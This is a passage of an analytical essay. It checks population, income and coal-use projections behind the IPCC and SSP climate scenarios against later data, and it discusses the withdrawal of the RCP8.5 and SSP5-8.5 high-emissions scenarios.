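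The UN first issued official probability ranges for its population projections in July 2014, according to *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections* (2015). Twelve years of data are a weak test of these ranges, because errors over such a short period come largely from the starting counts. A decade ago the UN put the chance that world population would stop growing this century at about 30%, but UN DESA now puts it at 80%.

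This does not prove that the first figure was wrong. If forecasters always update correctly, at most 38% (30 ÷ 80) of the events they first rate at 30% can ever rise to 80%, because 80% of those that do must happen and only 30% of the whole group will. The change is therefore mildly surprising, but well within what a good forecaster would experience.

### The IPCC scenarios and the 2020 count

The UN estimates that world population was about 7.84 billion in mid-2020 and 8.2 billion in 2025. The table compares the IS92 scenarios with the 2025 figure and the others with the 2020 figure.

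| Scenario | Year | Projected (billions) | Error | Projected for 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS92a, b and e | 2025 | 8.4 | +2% | 11.3 |
| IS92c and d | 2025 | 7.6 | −7% | 6.4 |
| IS92f | 2025 | 9.4 | +15% | 17.6 |
| SRES A1 | 2020 | 7.5 | −4% | 7 |
| SRES A2 | 2020 | 8.2 | +5% | 15 |
| SRES B1 | 2020 | 7.6 | −3% | 7 |
| SRES B2 | 2020 | 7.7 | −2% | 10.4 |
| SSP2 (2013 version) | 2020 | 7.6 | −3% | 9.0 |

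The actual population is well within the ranges of both IS92 and SRES. The middle IS92 projection was only 2% too high after 35 years. SSP2, which started from 2010, had as large an error after ten years as B1 had after 30.

SSP2 projected that world population would grow by 1.0% a year from 2010 to 2020, but it grew by almost 1.2%. The 2021 paper by Pedersen and colleagues contains conflicting population results, and the one that puts growth below the whole SSP range must be wrong, because growth was faster than in SSP2.

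In the 2024 talk *Updating SSPs’ Population and Human Capital Projections*, KC, Dhakad and colleagues, the demographers who made the SSP projections, argued that a projection "cannot be wrong" because it only works out the consequences of a scenario. But they added that they try to make the medium scenario, SSP2, a forecast, so it is fair to judge it as one.

### Why the middle SSP rose by 900 million

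The same demographers rebuilt the SSP projections from 2020 data in *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections* (KC, Dhakad and colleagues, 2024). They raised the SSP2 population for 2100 from 8.99 to 9.89 billion, and the projected peak moved from 9.4 billion in 2070 to 10.1 billion in 2080. The table shows how far the old projection was from the 2020 estimate in each region, and how much the projection for 2100 changed.

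| Region | Projected for 2020 (millions) | Estimated for 2020 (millions) | Estimate higher by | Change in projection for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,268 | 1,344 | 6% | +35% |
| Asia | 4,557 | 4,648 | 2% | +3% |
| Europe | 748 | 747 | 0% | −5% |
| Latin America | 651 | 650 | 0% | −2% |
| Northern America | 372 | 373 | 0% | −14% |
| Oceania | 42 | 44 | 5% | −7% |
| World | 7,639 | 7,805 | 2% | +10% |

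The projection for Africa's population in 2100 rose by 928 million, more than the increase for the world. Changes for other regions nearly offset one another.

Two things had gone differently in Africa. First, fewer people died than expected, especially children. Worldwide, life expectancy in 2015–2019 was 69.8 years for men and 74.9 for women, against projections of 68.4 and 73.0, and the difference was largest in Africa. HIV treatment helped a great deal. In Botswana, men were living 14 years longer than the 2013 projection had assumed. (Past UN projections made the opposite mistake in sub-Saharan Africa, where they put life expectancy almost five years too high after 20 years.)

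Fertility fell more slowly than expected in Africa, and also in some countries outside sub-Saharan Africa. In Egypt, it rose from 3.0 children per woman in 2008 to 3.5 in 2014. Egypt's 2020 population was 12% above the old projection, and the new projection for 2100 is 50% above the old one. For Pakistan, the figures are 9% and 57%.

Even where the old projection closely matched the 2020 population, the figure for 2100 sometimes changed considerably. The old projection for Northern America was almost exactly right for 2020, but KC and colleagues cut the figure for 2100 by 71 million because life expectancy was rising more slowly and fewer migrants were arriving. India's 2020 population was within 0.3% of the old projection, but its figure for 2100 fell by 11%.

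KC and colleagues kept most of their assumptions for 2050 and 2100, which came from a survey of experts in 2010–2011. For high-fertility countries, they dropped the old 2030 fertility figure and drew a new path from the observed rate to the old 2050 figure. They did much the same for life expectancy, drawing a straight line from the latest estimates to the old end-of-century values. So most of the extra 900 million people come from updated starting values and new paths to the same long-run assumptions.

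If the world had started 2% larger in 2020 and then grown as in the old projection, it would have had about 0.2 billion more people in 2100. The remaining 0.7 billion come from faster growth after 2020, a difference that averages only 0.09 percentage points a year but compounds over eight decades. The old projection's growth rate had already been too low by 0.16 points a year in the 2010s.

The other SSPs changed too:

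| Scenario | Fertility assumption | 2100, 2013 version (billions) | 2100, revised (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Low | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| SSP2 | Medium | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| SSP3 | High | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| SSP4 | High in high-fertility countries, low elsewhere | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| SSP5 | Low, with high migration | 7.4 | About 7.4 |

"High" means birth rates 20% above the medium assumption until 2040 and 25% above it from 2060, at each level of education. "Low" means the same percentages below, except that SSP1 and SSP5 use half those percentages for countries where fertility is already low. The 2013 version of SSP5 assumed high fertility in rich countries, but the revision dropped this, so SSP1 and SSP5 are now almost identical. The SSP4 projection rose the most and now resembles SSP3.

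Only SSP2 of the five SSPs lies within the UN's 95% range. SSP3, the storyline behind CMIP7's High scenario, has a population in 2100 more than 3 billion above the top of that range. The SSPs are meant to explore extremes, but the UN considers a population that large very unlikely.

### Forecasts that point lower

The UN lowered its middle figure while the SSP demographers were raising theirs. The 2024 edition of the UN's projections has about 700 million fewer people in 2100 than the UN expected a decade earlier, mainly because fertility has been lower than expected in some of the largest countries, particularly China. Fertility also fell slightly faster than expected in Nigeria, Kenya and a few other African countries, but more slowly than expected in Ethiopia, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its latest in October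 2026.

Vollset and colleagues (2020), at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, projected that world population would peak in the 2060s and be 8.8 billion in 2100. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick projected a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻. They estimated that world fertility might fall below the replacement level, at which each generation replaces itself, in 2026.

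| Projection | Peak | Population in 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| SSP2, 2013 version | 9.4 billion in 2070 | 9.0 |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion in the 2060s | 8.8 |
| UN, 2022 | 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s | 10.4 |
| SSP2, revised | 10.1 billion in 2080 | 9.9 |
| UN, 2024 | 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s | 10.2 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | 9.0 billion in 2056 | Below 9.0 |

IHME's 95% range for 2100 is 6.8 to 11.8 billion, and the UN's is 9.0 to 11.4 billion. IHME's central figure is just below the UN's range, while the UN's central figure is well inside IHME's.

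Much of the disagreement is about what happens after fertility falls below two children per woman. The UN assumes a slight recovery. KC and colleagues assume that fertility in every country slowly approaches 1.75 children per woman, so it rises in countries where it has fallen to 1.6 or lower. They assume that China's rate rises from 1.1 in 2022 to 1.4 in 2050. Each generation is about 17% smaller than the one before at 1.75 children per woman and 43% smaller at 1.2.

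Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that fertility was still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories and had clearly levelled off in none. Demographers in a 2023 survey, cited by KC and colleagues, doubted that fertility would recover where it is very low, which would mean fewer people in 2100. But they also expected it to fall more slowly in high-fertility countries than the UN and the SSP demographers assume, which would mean more people.

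Past projections have erred in both directions, so their record does not show whether the higher or lower forecasts are more likely to be right. The UN's projections for 2000 were all too high, and SSP2 was too low within ten years. The latest news on fertility supports the lower forecasts, but not every new projection has come down. The US Census Bureau expects about 10.23 billion people by 2060, according to Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026).

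These projections differ unusually early. In the mid-2050s the revised SSP2 has about 9.8 billion people, 9% more than Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's peak. The UN's projections for 2000 were never more than 7% out, even over 40 years, so either SSP2 or their forecast will probably be unusually inaccurate. Birth counts should show which is closer well before population totals do. SSP2 has roughly 133 million births a year until about 2040, and if fertility keeps falling as fast as the lower forecasts imply, the actual number will drop below that within a few years. The uncertainty will last longest in countries with poor birth records, where demographers rely on surveys and occasional censuses.

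## Income projections compared with later national accounts

Emissions in the SSP baselines grew faster than actual emissions after 2005, mainly because the baselines overestimated growth in income per person. The income projections come from economic growth models, and the models' results for poor countries depend mainly on how fast modellers assume those countries will catch up with rich ones.

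### How the growth models work

Economists call the catch-up idea conditional convergence. A poor country can grow fast by copying technology that already exists elsewhere, while a rich country has to wait for new inventions. Growth is fastest in the countries furthest behind and slows as they catch up. The convergence is "conditional" because countries approach different income levels. A country with heavily regulated markets or weak institutions approaches a lower level than the richest countries do, so it can converge and still be fairly poor.

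One of the three teams that projected incomes for the SSPs, Leimbach, Kriegler and colleagues (2017), in *Future growth patterns of world regions*, used a standard formula from growth economics:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is GDP, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers, adjusted for schooling (a worker with 16 years of school counts as 4.4 workers with none). The exponent α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, usually about a third. A is total factor productivity, which covers everything that lets people produce more from the same labour and machines. Growth in A generally contributes the most to growth in income per person.

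Catch-up works through A. The OECD's team, whose results became the marker income figures, used a rule that Chateau, Dellink and colleagues, in *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure*, an early version of that work, give as:

A this year = A last year × (ceiling ÷ A last year)^ρ

Here ρ is the speed of convergence, which they set at between 1% and 5% a year for the different drivers of growth. If a country's productivity is a quarter of its ceiling and ρ is 2%, its productivity grows by 2.8% in the first year (4^0.02 = 1.028). Growth slows to 1.4% a year once productivity reaches half of the ceiling. The ceiling also rises as richer countries invent things, so the country never quite reaches it. If the ceiling rises by 0.7% a year, the country's productivity settles at about 70% of the ceiling and also grows by 0.7% a year.

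Modellers can therefore make a scenario richer or poorer by changing how fast the frontier (the productivity of the leading country) moves and how fast the other countries close the gap. Leimbach and colleagues used these settings, and got these results for 2010 to 2100:

| Scenario | Frontier growth, % a year | Speed of convergence | Income growth in rich countries, % a year | Income growth in poor countries, % a year | World income per person in 2100 |
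|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | 0.7 | High | 1.0 | 4.1 | $77,000 |
| SSP2 | 0.7 | Medium | 1.1 | 3.5 | $63,000 |
| SSP3 | 0.35 | Low | 0.6 | 1.6 | $24,000 |
| SSP4 | 0.7 | Low for poor countries, medium for others | 1.1 | 2.3 | $46,000 |
| SSP5 | 1.05 | High | 1.6 | 4.4 | $120,000 |

The incomes are in 2005 dollars at purchasing power parity (PPP). They differ somewhat from the OECD's marker figures, but the scenarios rank in the same order at the top and bottom.

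Poor countries grow faster than rich ones in every scenario, including SSP3. In SSP2, income per person in today's poorest countries grows 3.5% a year for 90 years, which multiplies it by 22. The early OECD figures also show poor countries catching up. In 2010 the richest country had 249 times the income per person of the poorest. By 2100 the ratio falls to 18 in SSP3 and to 5 in SSP2, where no country has an income below $28,000 per person.

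Liu and McKibbin (2025) found that over the last six decades income per person rose nearly tenfold in upper-middle-income countries and fourfold in high-income countries, but barely changed in low-income countries. Grouping countries by their present income exaggerates the contrast, because poor countries that grew quickly are no longer in the low-income group. Still, a large group of countries failed to catch up over those 60 years, and none of the five SSPs includes such a group.

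### Exchange rates and the Castles–Henderson dispute

The size of the starting gap matters as much as the speed at which it closes, because a country that seems further behind has more catching up to do. The SSP modellers measured the gap at PPP, while the SRES team mostly used market exchange rates. In 2003 Ian Castles, a former head of Australia's statistics bureau, and David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD, argued that using market exchange rates had inflated the SRES projections.

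A market exchange rate mainly reflects the prices of things countries trade, such as oil and machinery. Haircuts, rents and bus fares are much cheaper in poor countries, so converting incomes at the market rate understates what people there can buy. In SRES, average income in rich countries was about 16 times that in poor countries in 1990, and the scenarios cut this ratio to between 1.5 and 4.2 by 2100. At purchasing power parity (PPP), the starting ratio would have been far smaller, so poor countries could have reached the same end point with much less growth. Castles and Henderson concluded that even the lowest SRES scenarios had too much growth in poor countries, and therefore too much CO2.

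They were right about income, but the inference from income to CO2 emissions is weaker. In an invented example, a poor country emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per person. A modeller assumes that in 100 years it will have an income of $100,000 per person and emit 0.1 kg of CO2 per dollar, like the rich countries.

| | Market exchange rates | PPP |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person at the start | $2,500 | $10,000 |
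| Income per person after 100 years | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Income growth, % a year | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| CO2 per dollar at the start | 0.8 kg | 0.2 kg |
| CO2 per dollar after 100 years | 0.1 kg | 0.1 kg |
| Change in CO2 per dollar, % a year | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| CO2 per person after 100 years | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

Measured at market exchange rates, the country's income is a quarter of its PPP value, so it has to grow much faster. Its emissions per dollar are four times higher, so they have to fall much faster. The exaggerated income growth and the exaggerated fall in emissions per dollar cancel, and emissions per person end up the same.

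Nakicenovic, Grübler and their co-authors made a similar argument in their reply. They pointed out that energy modellers commonly used market exchange rates and that SRES had also reported some results at purchasing power parity (PPP). The choice of unit does not change how much fuel people burn. The IPCC's 2007 report also concluded that the choice made little difference to projected emissions as long as modellers used one unit consistently.

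The cancellation is complete only if modellers let CO2 per dollar converge in the same way as income. If the modeller in the example combined the fast income growth from the left-hand column with the fall in CO2 per dollar from the right-hand one, emissions per person would reach 40 tonnes instead of 10. In 2004, the economist Warwick McKibbin and two colleagues tested this in a model of the world economy and found that assuming convergence at market exchange rates made emissions about 40% higher by 2100. That error is large, but it is much smaller than the difference in income growth alone would suggest, and smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest SRES scenarios.

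The criticism mattered more for people who used the SRES incomes directly, for example to estimate how many people would be too poor to protect themselves from floods, because nothing in that use offsets any error in income. The SSP teams switched to PPP, but the unit still matters because the figures differ so much. Leimbach and colleagues put world GDP in 2100 at $309 trillion to $906 trillion at PPP, depending on the scenario, but about $150 trillion to $550 trillion at market exchange rates.

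Castles and Henderson feared that SRES had projected too much growth in Asia, but in the 2000s Asia grew faster than projected, which shows that a flawed method does not always err in the expected direction.

### What happened after the SSP projections

In *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs*, the OECD modellers Dellink, Chateau and colleagues (2024) compared their original SSP2 growth path with updated figures for 2013 to 2025. They found that it matched them more closely for some regions than for others, and illustrated this with the G7 and sub-Saharan Africa.

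In the SSP2 projections by Leimbach and colleagues, income per person in rich countries grows by 1.4% a year from 2010 to 2040. Actual growth in the G7 was roughly 1% to 2% in most years of the 2010s, so the projection was about right apart from 2020, when the pandemic hit.

Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa fell far short of projections. In the same SSP2 figures, income per person in low-income countries grows by 3.7% a year, or 44% over ten years. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that income per person in sub-Saharan Africa was about 2% lower than in 2015, which would leave it about a third below the projected path. The comparison is rough, because 3.7% is an average over 30 years and the low-income group does not match the region exactly, but neither difference is big enough to explain the gap. The shortfall also fits with the errors that Burgess and colleagues found in most developing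 regions.

In the conference draft *Updating the economic drivers in the SSPs*, Dellink, Atarody and colleagues attributed the African slump to volatile natural resource prices, which the original projections did not predict. They also noted that international trade had become a much weaker source of growth. In their model, countries that are more open to trade converge faster, so a stall in trade slows convergence.

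### The revised projections

Researchers have updated the SSP incomes in two ways. In one, Koch and Leimbach (2023), in *SSP economic growth projections*, incorporated new national accounts, new PPP rates, the pandemic and the latest short-term forecasts from the World Bank and the IMF. They then adjusted each path to return to its original income per person in 2100, to preserve the storylines. Even so, putting the new SSP2 incomes into DICE, a well-known climate-economy model, raised its estimate of the damage done by an extra tonne of CO2 by almost 30%.

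Riahi and van Vuuren announced the official update in *New release of the socioeconomic projections of the SSPs (version 3.0)*. It included new population figures and two new sets of GDP projections, one from the OECD team and one from a team at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) and the Vienna University of Economics and Business. A further release followed in May 2025. The storylines stayed the same, but according to Hausfather, income per person in 2100 is now about 10% to 25% lower in most scenarios and mostly unchanged in SSP3 and SSP4.

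Several things changed at once, and only some of them are bad news about growth.

The OECD team changed the price base of its projections from 2005 to 2017 PPP rates. According to slides by Dellink and colleagues, this change alone multiplies Ghana's income by about 2.5 and that of the United States by about 1.3. The measured gap between the two countries roughly halves, although actual incomes are unchanged. This is the Castles–Henderson problem on a smaller scale, since a model that starts with a smaller gap projects less catch-up growth. One reason the OECD team gave for rerunning the whole model was that the old growth rates, which were meant to close a larger gap, could push some poor countries past richer ones by 2100.

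The price base also affects the headline cut of 10% to 25%. Hausfather converted all the old projections to new prices by multiplying them by 1.235, the rise in US prices. Ghana's conversion factor is twice that, and the US factor is also slightly higher than 1.235. If other countries are similar, Hausfather's comparison puts the old incomes too low on the new scale, and the actual cut is larger than 10% to 25%.

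The pandemic explains only a small part of the gap. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, when forecasters had expected it to grow by about 3%, leaving it roughly 6% below forecast. If none of this one-off loss had been recovered, incomes in 2100 would be 6% lower, but much of it was recovered within a few years.

Population growth explains much of the change in SSP2's income per person. Hausfather found its GDP in 2100 largely unchanged, but the revised scenario has 9.9 billion people instead of 9.0 billion. Dividing the same GDP among 10% more people lowers income per person by 9%. In SSP5, where the population hardly changed, the cut in income per person has to come from lower GDP. The description of SSP4 is harder to follow, because the revision raised its population in 2100 by 43% but Hausfather describes the increase in its GDP as slight. GDP would also have to rise by 43% to leave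 income per person unchanged.

The remaining difference comes from the growth models. In *GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, the update from IIASA and Vienna, Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann (2024) re-estimated their model on data for 171 countries from 1970 to 2019 and reported lower incomes on average in all five scenarios. They attributed the differences mainly to less schooling in the new population projections, slower productivity growth, and slower convergence by poor countries because their workers have less education.

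Their income projections are also lower on average than the OECD team's. IIASA's *Basic Drivers* (2025), the official page for the data, recommends citing only the OECD team for GDP in the May 2025 release, so the official figures are the more optimistic of the two.

The revision is modest compared with the earlier errors. If a cut of 10% to 25% by 2100 came entirely from slower growth after 2025, growth would be 0.14 to 0.38 percentage points a year lower than before. The original projections for the developing regions had been off by 1 to 3 points. The modellers seem to have treated most of the shortfall as temporary.

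Old figures also stay in use for a long time. *Core Model Proposal #399* (Zhao, Patel and colleagues, 2024) sets out the change needed to move GCAM, the model behind the High scenario in CMIP7, to the new data from the 2013 income projections it had used until then.

### Bad luck or bias

The projections might have been reasonable and the shortfall bad luck, caused by an unusual run of crises, or the method might produce figures that are too high on average. The difference matters for projections to 2100 because only bad luck should even out over a century.

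Bad luck is a plausible explanation for the errors in the income projections. The financial crisis, the fall in commodity prices and the pandemic all came within 15 years, and no economist could have predicted when they would happen. If 2008 and 2009 are excluded, the errors for rich countries nearly disappear.

The modellers based the early years of their projections on forecasts from the IMF and similar bodies, and those forecasts were too high. In 2011, when the OECD team was working on its first projections, the IMF expected the world economy to grow by nearly 5% in 2016. It grew by a little over 3%. IMF forecasts are especially likely to be too high around recessions, which forecasters rarely predict. By the autumn of 2023, when the OECD team took its data for the update, the IMF expected growth of only about 3% five years ahead. The new SSPs therefore start from a more realistic base,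 which should reduce this source of bias.

The SSPs' treatment of crises after the forecast years is a more lasting problem. Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, objected that the scenarios contain no major disruptions to growth, although poor countries have had many. They concluded that the range of projections is too narrow and its lower end too optimistic.

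Leaving crises out of a projection biases it upward, even though each crisis is bad luck. In an invented example, a country's economy grows by 3% in a normal year, but each year there is a one in ten chance of a war, debt crisis or crash in export prices that shrinks it by 5% instead. Its average growth is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2%. A modeller who projects 3% because nobody can predict the crises will be about 0.8 points too high on average. Booms do not make up the difference, because an economy can shrink by 5% in a year far more easily than it can grow by 11%.

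The May 2025 release still has no way to project a collapse like Venezuela's in another country. IIASA warns that its figures for Afghanistan, Palestine, Syria and Venezuela leave out any further shocks after 2020 and are not reliable enough for studying those countries. The warning is sensible, but these are the countries that show what a collapse does to incomes.

The projected speed of catch-up also looks too high. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, fitted a statistical model to incomes in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. In the model, each country drifts towards a common world path at its own speed, measured by a half-life, the time it takes to close half the gap. The half-lives ran from 78 to 502 years (a 90% range across all countries). The spread of incomes between countries grew after 1950 and has been roughly stable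 since 1990. If countries keep moving between income groups as rarely as they did between 1960–1988 and 1989–2017, a country in the poorest quarter has more than a 75% chance of still being in the poorer half after 280 years.

In the early OECD figures for the SSPs, the ratio between the richest and the poorest country falls from 249 to 5 in SSP2. On the logarithmic scale that Müller and colleagues use, that gap halves about every 50 years. The ratio falls to 18 in SSP3 and 14 in SSP4, which gives half-lives of about 95 and 85 years. This measure is crude because it depends on only two countries at each date. By this measure, convergence in SSP2 is faster than the historical range, while in SSP3 and SSP4, which are meant to describe a divided world, it is near the fast end of that range.

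Burgess and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method, using two economic models to project growth for four income groups of countries (University of Colorado Boulder, *Study suggests 21st century economic growth will be slower than expected*, 2023). Both models projected slower growth than most economists expect and a larger gap between rich and poor countries. According to the release, what economists had considered the worst case might be the best case. Burgess added that the world would still become richer and more equal than it is today, so the dispute is about how fast incomes converge.

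SRES projected too little growth in Asia in the 2000s, so scenario makers do not always overestimate growth in poor countries. A simpler explanation for the errors in both SRES and the SSPs is that scenario makers project the recent past forward. The SRES team worked at the end of the slow 1990s, and the SSP teams worked just after developing countries' fastest decade of growth in a long time. If this explanation is right, the revised SSPs, which modellers built after a decade of weak growth, could turn out too low.

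The middle of the range also looks reasonable for the world as a whole. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) combined a survey of experts with a statistical projection from past trends. Its median for growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1% a year, compared with 2.0% in Leimbach and colleagues' projection for SSP2. The experts may have shared the modellers' optimism, and they answered before the pandemic.

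The width of the range is a bigger problem at this level. Christensen and colleagues put the standard deviation of their projection at 1.1 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 16% chance that world income per person will grow more slowly than in SSP3 (1.0% a year) and a 26% chance that it will grow faster than in SSP5 (2.8%). That leaves only about a 58% chance that growth will fall within the range of the five SSPs. Over 90 years, growth one standard deviation below the median would multiply average income by 2.4, and growth one standard deviation above it would multiply average income by 17.

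Müller and colleagues also found very wide uncertainty about income over the next 100 years, even with more than a century of data from many countries. They kept that conclusion in the published version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022). With that much uncertainty, 15 years of slow growth cannot rule out any of the SSPs as a description of world income in 2100.

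The evidence on poor countries is stronger, because the recent shortfall there is consistent with a century of earlier data. The original SSP2 probably projected incomes that were too high for sub-Saharan Africa, and the revision may not have lowered them enough. This matters less for emissions, since people in the poorest countries emit little CO2, than for estimates of how well those countries could cope with a warmer climate, which rely on the same income projections.

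## Coal, solar power and the withdrawal of the highest scenario

Errors about income in the poorest countries barely change projected global emissions, but errors about coal can change them enormously, especially at the top of the range. Between 2011 and 2026, the highest scenario that climate modellers commonly used was first RCP8.5 and then SSP5-8.5. Both reach 8.5 W/m² of radiative forcing by 2100 and depend on a huge increase in coal use. The designers of the CMIP7 scenarios have now dropped emissions that high as implausible. They have also dropped the lowest paths, though this got much less attention.

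### What the two scenarios assumed

RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 reach the same forcing but describe very different societies. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) starts from the A2 storyline of SRES and has 12 billion people with an average income of about $20,000 in 2100. Technology improves slowly, and energy intensity falls by 0.5% a year, half the rate of 1940–2000, so energy demand almost triples. SSP5-8.5 has only about 7 billion people, but they are much richer and use 3.3 times as much energy per person as people did in 2016.

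In RCP8.5, coal use rises almost tenfold between 2000 and 2100. Later writers usually describe a fivefold increase because they count from the 2010s, after Chinese growth had already raised world coal use by half or more. Even with 12 billion people in 2100, a fivefold rise means about three times as much coal per person.

Companies turn some of that coal into liquid fuel for vehicles as conventional oil becomes scarce and expensive around the middle of the century. The technology exists, but Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) pointed out in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* that it supplied far less than 1% of the world's liquid fuel.

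Both scenarios also keep renewable energy expensive. In RCP8.5, the cost of renewable technologies falls by less than 10% each time the world doubles its installed capacity. Kriegler, Bauer and colleagues (2017) deliberately gave renewables a "pessimistic outlook" in *Fossil-fueled development (SSP5)* because the SSP5 storyline directs innovation towards fossil fuels. Of the five storylines, only SSP5 had emissions high enough for 8.5 W/m².

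### How a high scenario became business as usual

According to Hausfather, Peters and Forster's May 2026 article *On the death of RCP8.5*, the RCP developers chose RCP8.5 to represent the high end, around the 90th percentile, of the baselines (scenarios without climate policy) available at the time. Other baselines had emissions as low as RCP4.5's.

Many researchers nevertheless treated RCP8.5 as the expected outcome without climate action. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a 2020 paper on coral reefs, calls it the "business-as-usual" scenario. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a 2021 study of South Korea, describes it as what happens if current emissions continue. This misdescribes the scenario, in which emissions roughly triple.

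The South Korean study then compares damage under RCP8.5 with damage under RCP4.5 to estimate the benefit of policy. If the world was never heading for RCP8.5, the comparison overstates that benefit. Using RCP8.5 to test whether a sea wall would survive an extreme future does not have this problem.

Hausfather and colleagues blamed a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. But the modellers contributed to the confusion when Riahi and colleagues described RCP8.5 in 2011 as a "relatively conservative business as usual case".

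### Whether the coal is there

While preparing assignments for students in 2013, Justin Ritchie, then a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, noticed that coal use in the scenarios started to climb steeply around 2040 and wondered why, according to BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017).

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi traced the scenarios' heavy use of coal to a 1997 paper by the energy economist Hans-Holger Rogner, whose estimates of fuel supplies many integrated assessment models use. Energy analysts distinguish reserves, which companies can extract profitably with current technology, from resources, which include everything geologists think is in the ground. Rogner argued that reserves are a poor guide to how much fuel will be available over a whole century. For decades, known oil reserves have been enough for 30 to 50 years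 of production, because companies keep turning resources into reserves.

To allow for this, Rogner assumed that extraction becomes 1% more productive every year. Oil that costs $40 a barrel to extract now would cost about $24 in 50 years. The supply curves list such fuel at the later, lower price from the start. Some models correct for this by recalculating costs in each period, but others use the curves directly, which gives them an almost unlimited supply of coal at prices close to today's.

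Ritchie and Dowlatabadi objected that nobody had tested the 1% figure for coal. They found that the theory explained the running costs of oil and gas production since the 1970s fairly well, but not what had happened in coal mining.

They also argued that the models treat oil and coal reserves as comparable when they are not. Oil companies have little reason to pay to look for oil they will not sell for 50 years, so oil reserves look small. Coal reserves have been large enough for 100 to 900 years of production, because analysts assess them differently. A model that needs more energy every year until 2100 therefore runs out of known oil and turns to coal. To check this, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi calculated coal's share of coal and oil combined in the baselines behind the IPCC's 2014 report. The trend in that share changed around 2030 in the median and around 2050 at the 20th and 80th percentiles,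 roughly when known oil would run out.

The history of coal use is also evidence against the scenarios. Coal use per person has been fairly steady since the 1920s. It has averaged 18 gigajoules (GJ) a year since 1965, and China's boom raised it only to about 21 GJ. Yet 98% of the 2014 baselines, and every SSP marker except SSP1, include a long period of growth in coal use per person.

The world produced about 150 exajoules (EJ) of coal in 2016. If production grew fivefold at a constant rate, to 750 EJ in 2100, the total over those 84 years would be roughly 31,000 EJ. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi cited recent estimates of recoverable coal ranging from 8,000 to 25,500 EJ. Keeping production at the 2016 level would use about 12,600 EJ over the same period, which is within that range.

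An earlier study by Capellán-Pérez and colleagues had given RCP8.5 a 12% chance, a figure that depended mainly on uncertainty about coal. The study treated estimates of recoverable coal published between 1913 and 2008 as equally reliable. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that without the outdated estimates the probability was almost zero, and they called RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely".

They considered whether more oil and gas could replace the missing coal. RCP8.5 already includes enough unconventional oil and gas, such as tar sands and shale, to average the equivalent of 180 million barrels of oil a day over the century. That is about twice world oil production in 2016, so there is little room to add more.

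Coal scarcity is a weaker argument against the highest scenario than the historical record is. Estimates of recoverable coal depend on prices and technology and can grow, as Rogner argued. Van Vuuren and colleagues still rely on this reasoning in the CMIP7 design. They acknowledged that fossil fuel use in the new High scenario is considerably larger than known reserves, but defended it because it is well below total resources, citing Rogner's paper.

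The difference in growth rates is harder to dismiss. Fivefold growth from 2016 to 2100 requires average growth of 1.9% a year, but coal emissions are on course to rise by only 0.6% in 2026.

### The cost of solar power

A small change in how fast solar power gets cheaper makes a very large difference over a century. Suppose solar electricity starts out costing four times as much as coal electricity, and the cost of coal electricity stays the same. The table shows how the ratio of solar to coal costs changes as the world builds more solar capacity.

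| Times capacity has doubled | Cost falls 10% per doubling | Cost falls 20% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

If the cost of solar power falls by 10% with each doubling of capacity, solar is still more expensive than coal after a thousandfold expansion. A model that picks the cheapest technology would build little solar, so capacity would rarely double and the cost would stay high. In RCP8.5, the investment cost of coal plants also keeps falling, which makes it even harder for solar to compete.

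The real cost fell faster than in either column. World solar capacity doubled about five times between 2010 and 2023, and the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by roughly 90%. In the example, a 90% fall would cut the ratio from 4 to 0.4 after five doublings. In most of the world, new solar plants now produce cheaper electricity than new coal plants.

Pessimistic assumptions about clean energy are reasonable in a high-emissions scenario, and solar power was expensive in 2011. The more serious problem is that coal use grew in nearly all the baselines, including those whose storylines did not require it.

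Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters brought these arguments to a wide audience in a 2020 comment in *Nature*. They asked other researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, because falling clean energy costs and flat coal use were making it less plausible every year. They rated SSP5-8.5 "highly unlikely" and SSP3-7.0 "unlikely", based on their own judgement rather than a calculation. They added that the case for cutting emissions "does not depend on having a 5C counterpoint". The IPCC also judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low in its 2021 report, which cited their comment.

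### The argument from cumulative emissions

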